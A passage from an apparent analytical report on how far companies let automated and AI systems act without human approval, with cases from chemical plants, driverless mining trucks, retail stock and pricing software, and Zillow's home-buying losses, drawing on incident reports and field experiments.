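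The run continued for 840 hours without a manual takeover, so none of these calls led anyone to stop the AI, and this turned out well. Sakura said that operators could disable the AI, yet several of them asked a manager first. If the manager had been asleep, a bad setting could have stayed in place longer than anyone had planned. The operators may also have hesitated because they knew the trial was aiming for a long continuous run. A plant could avoid this by telling operators in writing that they may stop the AI without asking and that nobody will blame them for a needless stop.

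Yokogawa sells the system and published the interview as a customer success story, so the team's claim that the AI's reliability is "100%" deserves little weight. The account of the phone calls deserves more, because a vendor has no obvious reason to invent nervous operators, although the story ends with them feeling comfortable. ENEOS Materials' *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), a progress report to a Japanese government safety council rather than to potential customers, offers some support by listing the AI as running continuously in the butadiene plant.

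The managers' incentives mattered too. The team won the company's President's Award, and colleagues elsewhere in the group knew them as the people from "that" production team. In the Dataiku poll, chief data officers expected more blame for failures than credit for success. At Yokkaichi, managers could gain plenty of credit from a subsidised trial with a willing vendor, and the separate safety equipment limited how bad a failure could be.

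### Other plants under direct control

The clearest other example of routine use is ENEOS's refinery in Kawasaki, which uses a different system, developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports that the system controlled a butadiene unit for two days in a test the companies announced in December 2021. Yokogawa called the later Yokkaichi run a world first. That depends on how "first" is defined, but Yokogawa's claim concerned AI that sets the valves directly, so the ENEOS test may not contradict it.

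The Kawasaki butadiene unit has run under AI control since January 2023, as Preferred Networks (2023) announced that August. A year later, ENEOS extended AI control to the unit that first separates crude oil into its components. The AI there monitors 24 key operating factors using up to 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves simultaneously, including when the refinery switches crude oils, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024).

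This is a much larger job than controlling two valves, and a refinery that loses its crude unit may have little left to process. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in "regular operation". It is less clear what the operators still do and under what conditions they take over. ENEOS planned to extend the AI to its other refineries and later sell it to other companies.

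Yokogawa has also deployed its system outside Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several of its AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. This process uses a liquid amine to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam to clean the amine for reuse. As at Yokkaichi, the companies trained the AI on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. They extended the AI's control across the process in three phases.

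In early results at Fadhili, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent. Operators intervened much less, though they still did sometimes. The system was running, but Aramco was still evaluating it in detail, a stage that took about a year at Yokkaichi.

### Agents for abnormal situations at Ruwais

In June 2025, the plastics maker Borouge and the control-equipment maker Honeywell announced an AI trial at Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. They said they aimed to create the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025). Unlike the AI at Yokkaichi, which makes routine adjustments all day, Honeywell's agents look for abnormal situations, such as a failing sensor, and respond before the problem becomes serious.

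*Ironies of Automation* described the opposite arrangement, in which machines do the routine work and a person handles emergencies. Honeywell argues for changing it because people are overloaded during emergencies. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Honeywell's Colin Hams said that an operator can actively monitor only three to five items during an abnormal event, when manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds.

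It is less clear what the agents may do without approval. Hams's presentation included automatic action, such as replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. But in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), his colleague Graeme Laycock also used the example of a faulty sensor, and described a system that makes changes "OK'd by the user". Users can pause the system and review its proposed changes. The product may well support both modes and let each plant choose. Which one Borouge used, and for which actions, is not public.

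People have more control over the list of possible responses. Honeywell uses a small language model to turn a plant's written procedures into automated instructions, and the plant's experts check each one before operators can use it. The AI does not invent a response during an emergency. In effect, the plant approves each response once, in advance and without time pressure, instead of every time the agent uses it. This seems a better use of a reviewer's attention than clicking through what might be hundreds of requests during an upset. The agent must still judge whether the situation is the one the procedure was written for.

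In several pilots, the system predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, according to Honeywell (2026). This warning could support either mode. It makes an approval step more practical because an operator can read and approve one recommendation in five minutes, though not twenty at once.

Borouge completed the proof of concept in a live production environment in January 2026. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) gives the company's results as estimates of potential: up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs. In June, Honeywell announced the commercial product, which one of its executives said "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The same announcement described Ruwais as a proof of concept. Borouge planned next to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether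 to extend it to its other facilities, but it has not published the results it would need to see.

Gathering enough evidence may take years, because abnormal situations are much rarer than valve adjustments. Supporting an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 decisions without an error, and an agent that handled two abnormal situations a day would need more than four years to make that many. Borouge could gather evidence sooner by simulating emergencies or pooling results with other plants. Chevron and TotalEnergies have used parts of the Honeywell system for guidance and early warnings, and ADNOC Gas tested two of the agents in late 2025. Guidance that a person acts on provides useful evidence about the AI's judgement, but not about how the plant behaves when the agent acts alone.

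### Advice at Marl and Antwerp

Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, has kept its AI in advisory mode. Its COMPAS system helps produce 1-butene, another chemical that is hard to separate from similar substances, at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. In November 2026, Evonik reported that the system gives recommendations on a dashboard and that operators make the final decision.

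The team first simulated more than a million operating scenarios using the physics and chemistry of the process, then trained AI models to reproduce the results. The models produce a recommendation within seconds, while the calculations used to take hours. The simulations cover conditions that rarely or never appear in the plant's own records, a gap in the data that also troubled the team in the Trane trials.

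Steam use per unit of product fell by around 6 percent in the first applications, and the team sees potential long-term savings of 9 to 18 percent. The gap between these figures and Yokkaichi's 40 percent does not show that direct control saves more, because the columns, baselines and previous methods all differ.

Evonik has not explained why a person still decides, or what would persuade it to change that. The reason may be partly how often someone has to decide. COMPAS recommends how to run the plant under current conditions, and if operators change that only a few times a shift, approving each change takes little time. At Yokkaichi, the same policy would have kept someone at the valves all day. Another possible reason is how COMPAS saves energy. Plants like these often run with a safety margin on product quality, and COMPAS finds out how much of that margin they can give up. With less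 margin, a bad recommendation is more likely to put product out of specification.

### Why the next unit takes so long

Advisory systems like Evonik's are probably closer to normal industry practice than Kawasaki's is. Rob McGreevy, chief product officer of the industrial software company AVEVA, expects AI agents to work mostly in advisory mode for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow and highly repetitive tasks. He said this in MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which AVEVA sponsored. His caution carries some weight because a vendor has little reason to understate its market. Controlling two valves at Yokkaichi fits his description well, but running Kawasaki's crude unit, with 13 valves and changing crude oils, is harder to call narrow.

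Disappointment with earlier technology can also make managers wary of a new system that had no part in it. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that industry speakers at a June 2026 conference said the Middle East was furthest along in adopting industrial AI. They said North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital experiments had not delivered the expected results.

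Even within the same company, success at one column doesn't transfer quickly to other processes. The Yokkaichi team told Yokogawa that they wanted to use the AI next in polymerisation, where butadiene becomes rubber, and expected it to be difficult. Polymerisation releases heat, and a badly controlled reaction can speed itself up, so an error can be more dangerous and leave less time to notice it. In February 2024, two years after the 35-day run, ENEOS Materials reported that it had started a second AI control project and was still preparing the training data. It didn't name the process.

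## Driverless haul trucks in mines

At Yokkaichi, separate safety equipment limited the harm the AI could do. A driverless mining truck can kill anyone in its way, yet mining companies have run them since 2008. These trucks are a good test of the idea that managers keep control wherever an error could be fatal.

### How a truck drives itself

BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a visit to Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore operation that the mining company Rio Tinto runs in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. More than 50 trucks drive themselves there, each able to haul 300 tonnes of rock. The system works roughly like this:

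1. Staff survey the mine's roads and enter them into a control system as a virtual map, with set courses for the trucks.
2. The system gives each truck a route. Screens in other vehicles show where the truck is about to go as a "permission line".
3. Every manned vehicle in the area carries high-accuracy GPS. The system draws a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and trucks slow down or stop to keep clear of it.
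4. Lasers and radar on the truck detect obstacles that are not on the map, such as a fallen rock, and the truck stops.
5. A truck that loses communication also stops, and people in any vehicle can press an emergency button to stop the system.

Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km from the mines, each oversee about 25 trucks. They direct the work and deal with problems, but they don't steer. Requiring them to approve each truck's actions would be impractical, because a truck at 40 km/h covers 11 metres in the second it takes someone to read a request. The realistic alternative to letting the trucks drive themselves was a driver in every cab.

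Driverless haul trucks can follow surveyed routes and stop for obstacles without machine learning. They are therefore better evidence of how managers act when a failure could kill someone than of how far managers trust machine learning.

### Fleets in Australia and China

Rio Tinto built up its fleet slowly. In 2018, ten years after its first trials, it had just over 80 autonomous trucks, which had moved about a quarter of the material at its Pilbara mines the year before. By the time of the BBC's visit, it had more than 360, about 84 percent of its trucks in the region.

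Its neighbours have since adopted driverless trucks too. BHP, the world's largest mining company, has converted all 41 trucks at its South Flank mine, according to Mining Monthly's *BHP's South Flank goes fully automatic*. It planned to automate about 85 percent of its ore haulage in the region within four years, International Mining reported. Fortescue had 183 autonomous trucks when it finished converting its Chichester mines, according to Mining Technology, though that count is several years old. At the Roy Hill mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, the operator and its supplier reported in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

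China now has far more autonomous haul trucks than Australia. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 worldwide in July, including 3,843 in China. The count includes trucks equipped to run autonomously that may still have drivers. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that one Chinese supplier, CiDi, has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines.

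The number of driverless haul trucks in China rose from 562 in July 2024 to 2,090 a year later, while Australia's rose from 927 to 1,024, according to Mining Technology. Unless the earlier count missed many trucks, nearly three-quarters of China's had been in service for less than a year by July 2025. Most Chinese mines can't have spent a decade building their own track record, as Rio Tinto did. They may have relied on other mines' experience or their suppliers' assurances.

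When a driverless truck breaks down or gets stuck, someone usually climbs into the cab and drives it away. Some mines are giving up this fallback. In August, the Chinese supplier EACON Mining Technology (2026) announced that its system was running a 136-tonne truck with no cab at a mine in northern China. Staff may still be able to drive such a truck remotely, but only if the network is working.

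### Safety and money point the same way

Matthew Holcz, who runs Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, told the BBC that the main reason for automating was workers' physical safety. He also estimated a productivity gain of about 15 percent, since the trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes. Rio Tinto calculated that in 2017 each autonomous truck ran about 700 hours more than a conventional one, or almost two hours a day, and that load and haul costs per unit were about 15 percent lower. Fortescue reported a 30 percent productivity gain. These are all company figures, and the companies may measure productivity differently.

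Rio Tinto needs far fewer people to run each truck, but says that nobody has lost a job because of automation. Some drivers became controllers, and others moved to excavators or to manual trucks elsewhere. In the video experiment, concern for jobs made managers less willing to adopt AI, so moving drivers into other jobs may have removed an objection that a safety record could not. Shane Roulstone, who co-ordinates a union alliance in the Pilbara, expects job losses once there are no other jobs to move workers into.

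The handover to driverless trucks does not show whether safety or money mattered more to executives, because both favoured it. Western Australia's mining regulator calls automating "a commercial decision" based on expected gains in productivity, efficiency and safety. A mine where driverless trucks were safer but cost more would be a better test of executives' priorities.

Driverless trucks can be safer even if the software drives no better than people, because nobody is aboard. Suppose a person and a software system each lose control of a truck once in 100,000 hours. Every loss of control endangers the driver if there is one, but a driverless truck endangers somebody only if another person is nearby. If that happens one time in ten, removing the driver reduces the number of events that endanger somebody by 90 percent.

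In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous truck on a ramp in Western Australia, and a tyre exploded and damaged the cab. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, point out that the consequences could have been worse in a manual truck. The danger to life was probably a reason for automating the trucks as well as an objection to it, because the driver had been the person most exposed to an error.

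### What the Western Australian code expects

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), the state's code of practice, sets out the conditions for running driverless haul trucks. Rio Tinto had been using them for seven years by then, and mine operators and manufacturers helped to write the code, so it probably records conditions that companies already found workable rather than ones that persuaded them to start.

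Its general standard, which applies even if communications fail, is "equivalent or better safety performance" than a manned operation would provide, where drivers get tired and make mistakes.

Much of the code concerns who can enter the trucks' work area. It recommends controlled entry points, perimeter protection and signs, and suggests separate roads for light vehicles. At Greater Nammuldi, the autonomous zone has gates, and a controller confirms by radio that each vehicle is visible in the system before it enters. The remaining manual trucks work in another part of the mine. A mining company can impose these controls because it controls the roads and can refuse entry to anyone without the right equipment, which would be impossible in a town.

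The code also calls for a system with a failed part to shut down to a safe condition. Its reporting table likewise requires a mine to report a truck that moves without a command or fails to stop, but not one that fails to start. Stopping is a simpler fallback than the one at Yokkaichi, where an operator had to take over the valves. But stopping halts production, and a mine that has moved most of its drivers to other work can't quickly put them back in the cabs.

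The code recommends that the companies that build a system and those that use it agree on their responsibilities and document them. These include job descriptions and formal appointments under the state's mine-safety act. The company must also use a project management plan to show the regulator that it can manage the change safely. People should therefore know before a failure that they will be accountable for it, unlike the middle managers who inherit algorithms that others chose.

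However, the code does not apply to remote operations centres, where companies increasingly put their controllers. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a shortage of controllers and cite a researcher who saw some of them work for up to six hours without a break. If each of 25 trucks needs two minutes of attention an hour, the controller is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. A network failure that stops ten trucks at once could easily overwhelm the controller.

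### A junction that existed only in the software

In August 2014, a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine hit a manned water cart, a vehicle that sprays roads to keep down dust. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control-room operator on the night shift had directed the truck to turn right at a junction and make a loop to stop under an excavator. The junction was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told drivers about it.

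The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go, and he realised too late to get clear. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

The collision took seconds, but the mistake in the virtual map had existed since somebody released the loop for use, and nothing revealed it until two vehicles met there. Faster obstacle detection might have made the collision less severe, but checking the map against the real road would have prevented it. That check could have taken place in daylight with no truck moving.

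A person had ordered the turn, so requiring more human approval of the truck's movements would not have helped either. Both the operator and the truck relied on a map that the water-cart driver didn't share.

The regulator attributed the collision to inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* links the collision to the code of practice that the state approved the next year. Work on the code took about 18 months, so it must have begun before the collision, but the finished code includes a warning about failing to turn a virtual intersection into an actual one.

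Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 published summaries of incidents with autonomous trucks in the state between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 incidents, a manned vehicle crossed a truck's permission line and made it brake. Seven of those incidents ended in a collision. Some drivers misread the screen, and one was distracted by it. In another case, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres from a turning truck, and its driver neither stopped nor reported it. The researchers suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop.

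### Trucks that stopped and then moved

Stopping a truck is only safe if it stays stopped. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state department that then regulated mine safety, describes how two trucks drove off in December 2019 as operators were about to board them.

A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles lost communication. Two trucks that were still connected stopped only because the system was keeping them away from nearby vehicles that had lost communication. Staff assumed that these two trucks had lost it too.

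Two operators went to drive the trucks away by hand. Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the disconnected vehicles, which removed the virtual bubbles around them. When the last bubble disappeared, the trucks were no longer blocked, so they sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

The mistaken belief lasted from the network failure until the horns sounded. The operators did not notice the lights on the trucks, which showed that they were in "exception" mode (a temporary stop) rather than suspended. Earlier communication problems may have made them less alert. Even the first published summary stated that the two trucks had lost communication.

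Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that all the equipment had worked as designed. The staff had removed a safety control because they misunderstood what it did. A manager who tests only whether a truck stops when the network fails would not find this problem. The test also has to cover what makes the truck start again and whether a person standing beside it can tell that it might start.

DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people can approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also called for reliable networks, better training and a risk assessment wherever staff can override safety controls. It recommended that mines consider moving stranded trucks remotely so that nobody has to board them.

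An earlier collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine also involved a restart. In February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when its wi-fi failed. When the connection returned, the truck detected a parked truck behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into it. Nobody was in the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reasonably disagree, since the truck hit an obstacle it had already detected.

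### Wet roads

The trucks are also poor at recognising a slippery road. Ten of the 53 incidents involved a loss of traction. In one, an empty truck was going down an overwatered ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slipped. It braked, left its path, braked harder and slid into a roadside bank of earth, all within nine seconds. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed, although emergency braking may not be the best response to a skid.

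Controllers can't see the road surface either, so they depend on people at the mine to tell them when to slow the trucks. Moving the control room to Perth makes it harder to detect poor road conditions.

In March 2019, two driverless trucks travelling at 27 and 14 km/h collided in heavy rain at the Jimblebar mine. Mining Technology reported that no workers were present and that the state's code offered little guidance on rain beyond suspending operations in bad weather. The mine suspended autonomous operations and began an investigation. Fully Loaded reported that the state regulator, DMIRS, issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls until it had completed its own investigation and a review of the mine's working methods.

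Suspending every truck after one collision makes sense when the trucks share software and could all misjudge the same wet ramp, though it would seem excessive with human drivers.

### Are driverless trucks safer than manned ones?

The available comparisons favour driverless trucks by a wide margin, but they all use the mining companies' own records:

| Comparison | Result | Who supplied the figures |
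|---|---|---|
| Haul-truck incidents at Jimblebar over the four years spanning the change to autonomous trucks | Rate fell by more than 90% | BHP's records, analysed by outside researchers |
| Collision incidents at Jimblebar and at BHP's non-autonomous mines | 75% fewer at Jimblebar | BHP |
| Collision near misses at autonomous and manual sites | About ten times fewer at autonomous sites | Rio Tinto |
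| Injuries attributed to autonomous trucks, 2008 to 2018 | None | Rio Tinto |

The two figures for the Jimblebar mine differ because one compares the mine with its own past and the other compares it with different mines. Roads, traffic and safety practices can change over four years, and mines differ in layout, so neither comparison is perfect.

Rio Tinto's driverless trucks had moved a billion tonnes by 2018, and the company reported no injuries attributed to them. If each load was 300 tonnes, that is about 3.3 million loads. Zero injuries in that many would support an injury rate below about one in 1.1 million loads, if the loads were independent. But the company did not give the rate for its manned trucks for comparison, and attributing an injury to a driverless truck requires judgement about what caused it.

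Differences in reporting could bias the comparisons either way. A driver may keep quiet about a near miss, whereas a driverless truck leaves a record. Staff replayed the data to discover that the light vehicle had failed to stop at the junction. Such records could make driverless fleets look worse than they are. But companies that have spent heavily on automation have a reason to publish their most favourable comparison.

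Outside research on driverless haul trucks came late. Pascoe's 2020 doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, was the first evaluation of such incidents at a mine, 12 years after Rio Tinto began its trials. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues accept that the collision risk is markedly lower than with manual trucks, although much of their paper is about what goes wrong. Roulstone, whose union members work around the trucks, praised Rio Tinto's procedures for keeping people safe near them, but pointed to a serious collision involving one of the company's driverless trains.

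Reporting differences alone are unlikely to explain a reduction of 75 or 90 percent, so the driverless trucks are probably safer. How much safer can't be calculated from the regulator's 53 summaries, because they don't include the hours the trucks worked. If mines had to report those hours along with incidents for both manned and driverless trucks, anyone could calculate both incident rates.

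## Stock orders, prices and house purchases

A mistake by a stock-ordering system usually leaves a shop with an unwanted car part, while a mistake by a driverless truck can kill someone. Retailers make thousands of these ordering decisions, and each one looks safe to hand over to software. Many retailers still let staff override the software, and staff often do. A few have measured what the overrides earn or cost. Zillow, an American property-listing company, used software to help price houses it bought. No single purchase could have hurt the company much, but it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in a few months.

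### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

An American car parts chain built a tool to find products that sold poorly in particular stores and free the shelf space. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the tool predicted demand for each product in each store from local car registrations, the weather and the product's history. The chain's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of the removals the tool proposed.

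*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers knew something the tool didn't. For each product, the chain followed the tool in a random 15 percent of the stores and the buyers in the other 85 percent. The trial covered more than 30,000 products over 12 months, but the main analysis used only the roughly 4,400 that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores.

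The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. They lost money on mature and declining products, which were the vast majority, but raised profitability by more than 23 percent on products new to the market.

New products have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers can ask the manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle repairs and order parts from the original manufacturer, so the manufacturer learns which parts are failing well before independent shops do. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers constantly exchange this kind of information.

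The average loss is less certain than the difference between new and old products. The chain assumed that holding stock costs 25 percent of its value a year. If the true figure is 30 percent, the tool's overall advantage is significant only at the 10 percent level, but the buyers' advantage on new products remains clear.

The buyers could hardly have learned this from experience. Stock in this business turns over about once a year, so a bad decision takes months to show. A part that a buyer wrongly keeps stays visible on the shelf, but when a store wrongly drops a part, the customer needs the car and goes elsewhere, and nobody records the lost sale. Very little was at stake in each decision, but mistakes took far longer to detect than they did with a steam valve.

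Based on these results, the chain should let the tool remove older products without approval but keep letting buyers override it on new ones. A single policy for all products would lose money on one group or the other.

### Changing the forecast instead of the order

The same two researchers and a co-author later studied people who intervened at an earlier point. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports an experiment at a spare-parts chain, possibly the same one. For some products, merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to set stock levels. For others, the chain removed that power and relied on automation alone. Profitability was 4.92 percent higher where merchants could change the forecast.

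This seems to contradict the earlier experiment. The difference may be because a merchant who corrects a forecast adds information and the algorithm still works out what it means for each store, while a buyer who vetoes a removal replaces the algorithm's whole answer. But the experiments also involved different decisions, so they can't show how much the stage at which people intervened mattered. In both experiments, people helped most with new products.

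The gains were also concentrated in a small share of the products. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross profit, the top fifth accounted for 97 percent of the net gain. Further down the ranking, between the 20th and 40th percentiles, the merchants' changes significantly reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for 79 percent of low-earning established products, almost as many as the 82 percent for high-earning ones. Much of their effort therefore went into products where it added no profit or reduced it.

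A change to a forecast helps only if it tends to correct the algorithm's error. Call that error ε and the merchant's change η. The variance of the final error, a measure of how widely it scatters, is

variance of ε + variance of η + 2 × covariance of ε and η

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. At this chain, the merchants' changes added about 2,360 to the variance and the covariance term removed about 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770. Random changes of the same size would have added the 2,360 and removed nothing. Even a well-informed merchant can therefore make forecasts worse by changing too many of them.

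More accurate forecasts did not always lead to more profit, and Kesavan and colleagues warn against pursuing accuracy for its own sake. An error of ten units matters more for an expensive part that sells steadily than for a cheap one that hardly sells. A manager who judges a system by its average forecasting error may therefore give it control of the wrong products.

Other overrides seem to reflect habit more than knowledge. A talk abstract from the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes store managers using an automatic replenishment system. They repeatedly delayed orders that the system recommended, rushed to place orders that it didn't, and tended to inflate the quantity when they followed a recommendation.

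### Why Zara's managers cut prices too soon

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, gave its managers software for setting prices in end-of-season clearance sales. A sale lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country decides each week which prices to cut. In 2008, a pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, so it expected them to follow the software without being forced to.

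Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined what happened after the wider launch. In the winter 2010 sale, the managers responsible for 56 countries responded to the recommended prices as follows:

| Type of country | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara owned the stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| A franchise owned the stores | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

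When managers departed from the software's recommendations, they often cut a price that it had recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was about 20 percent.

The managers were still following their rule of thumb from before the software arrived, which was to cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or when they wanted to merge two price groups and have fewer prices to set. The software aimed for the most revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. At €60 it would sell 70 and take €4,200, while at €40 it would sell all 100 but take €4,000.

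The data fit this explanation. In stores that Zara owned, each extra week the stock would last raised the chance that managers departed from the software's recommendation by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 39 percent. Each extra price group in a product range raised it by 2.6 points. Franchise managers followed the software slightly more often when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they were glad of the help. Because overrides varied with workload, they can't have reflected only what managers knew about the clothes.

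When managers overrode the software, they most often cut prices early, a choice that looks worse because they could not undo it. Zara's rules did not allow a price to rise again during a sale, and managers could not separate price groups that had merged. A manager who waited a week could still cut the price.

Zara then changed what the screen displayed. Like the old reports, the first version had shown stock levels and sales speed prominently. In 2011, Zara added the measure the software was designed to maximise, clearance revenue as a share of the opening stock's value at regular prices. This had no significant effect, probably because managers couldn't tell whether a given score was good.

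In 2012, Zara began showing each manager their score from the same week of the previous year beside the current one. Franchise managers then followed the software about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to the managers of Zara-owned stores. In the laboratory, letting people adjust a model slightly had made them more willing to use it, but Zara's managers could already change any price. They seem to have needed a way to tell how well they were doing.

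The franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence the most, by 15 points, while adherence among those who had followed it most fell by nearly 5. Some of that pattern would appear anyway, because people with an unusually high or low score in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next, but this can't explain the rise in the overall average. Because Zara made the change everywhere at once, something else that affected franchises in 2012 could have contributed.

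The study measures how often managers followed the software but does not establish which overrides lost money. Some managers may have known about a local holiday or a rival's sale. Revenue improved as adherence rose, which is consistent with the pilot's results, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not have a randomised comparison like the one at the car-parts chain. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70 percent of the recommendations on average.

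Zara deliberately left the final decision with its managers. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe the opposite default at Zalando, a large European online retailer, where algorithms price the vast majority of products and managers monitor the results and can override them. This is direct control with an override. If a manager is too busy to look at a product, the algorithm's price stays in place, and a wrong price can remain until somebody checks it.

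### What Zillow lost and how its executives explained it

House buying also looked like a business of many small decisions. Zillow Offers bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. In its last full quarter, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its average sale price was about $387,000, and the company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so losing the entire value of one house would have had little effect on its finances.

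On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The division that included Zillow Offers had lost $422 million before tax in three months. This included a $304 million write-down on homes that Zillow had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down equaled about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or 8 percent of the average sale price. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to take over.

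Rich Barton, the chief executive, explained the decision on Zillow's earnings call that day. The business depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had aimed to keep its average result per home each quarter within 2 percent of break-even. It made a profit of 5.76 percent in the second quarter and expected a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth.

Barton said that Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events such as the pandemic, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to assume such events wouldn't happen again. When the company applied the errors it had observed to its plans for a much larger business, it found a high likelihood of putting the whole company at risk at some point. He thought Zillow could solve its operating problems, and its forecasting problems in most markets, but that it would still have to risk too much capital to become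 large enough to offer competitive prices.

Barton's argument was that Zillow might have accepted an average loss but not the chance of a ruinous one, because it had a profitable advertising business to protect. He also cited a shortage of renovation workers and the fact that only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it, which left many of the others annoyed with the brand. However, an executive who closes a business has an incentive to blame an unpredictable market rather than the decision to expand.

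Zillow's second-quarter profit of 5.76 percent was nearly three times the top of its target range, so the forecasts were already failing, though the errors happened to make money. The profit should have raised more suspicion than it seems to have. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said the company had decided to grow after its first-quarter performance. A good track record should consist of small errors, so a run of large ones is a warning even when they are profitable.

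### How far people had changed the algorithm's prices

The evidence about who set Zillow's prices is more mixed than much of the press coverage, which blamed the software. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021) reported in its full headline that a real-estate algorithm had derailed the company's big bet.

Software played a large part. Zillow publishes an automated estimate of a home's value, the Zestimate. About eight months before the closure, it announced that it would use this figure as its initial cash offer for certain homes, according to *Zillow’s home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*. Citing an unnamed person familiar with the company, The Real Deal (2021) reported that Zillow used pricing specialists to resolve discrepancies and find comparable sales. It added that Zillow had nonetheless removed most human interaction from the process, while rivals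 such as RedfinNow had people review the automated prices.

However, current and former employees said Zillow had hired more than 100 pricing analysts to check the algorithm's figures against sales of similar homes. That is hard to reconcile with a process that had almost no people in it, though both descriptions could be true at different times or for different homes.

Shareholders who sued Zillow blame its executives. Their amended complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, alleges that executives thought the pricing model was offering too little and causing Zillow to miss its targets for the number of homes bought. They then allegedly overrode the model under a programme called "Project Ketchup", which added adjustments, called "overlays", to the model's prices and caused the company to overpay significantly. The complaint also alleges that Zillow meanwhile told investors it had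 improved the model.

These are allegations from people seeking compensation, and a complaint alone cannot prove them. But Parker's account on the earnings call is consistent with part of them. He said that in the first half of the year Zillow's forecasting had not kept up with rapidly rising prices, and that the company chose to buy more houses. In the second half prices rose much more slowly, and Zillow found it had paid too much.

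Mind Matters (2021) quotes Barton as saying Zillow had been "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices". If the shareholders are right, executives raised the offers on purpose, though they presumably didn't intend to pay more than the homes would fetch. Either way, the algorithm did not choose how fast to expand. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the $304 million came from the model's forecasts and how much from changes people made to them, but it does show that Zillow is not a simple case of an AI system that ran without human intervention and failed.

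The alleged overlays would have affected far more decisions at once than a buyer's veto at the car-parts chain, where misjudging one brake pad is a single mistake. An executive who wrongly adds 5 percent to every offer repeats the error thousands of times. At Zillow's volume and average sale price that quarter, an unjustified 5 percent would have cost about $187 million.

### A thousand errors that cancel, and a thousand that don't

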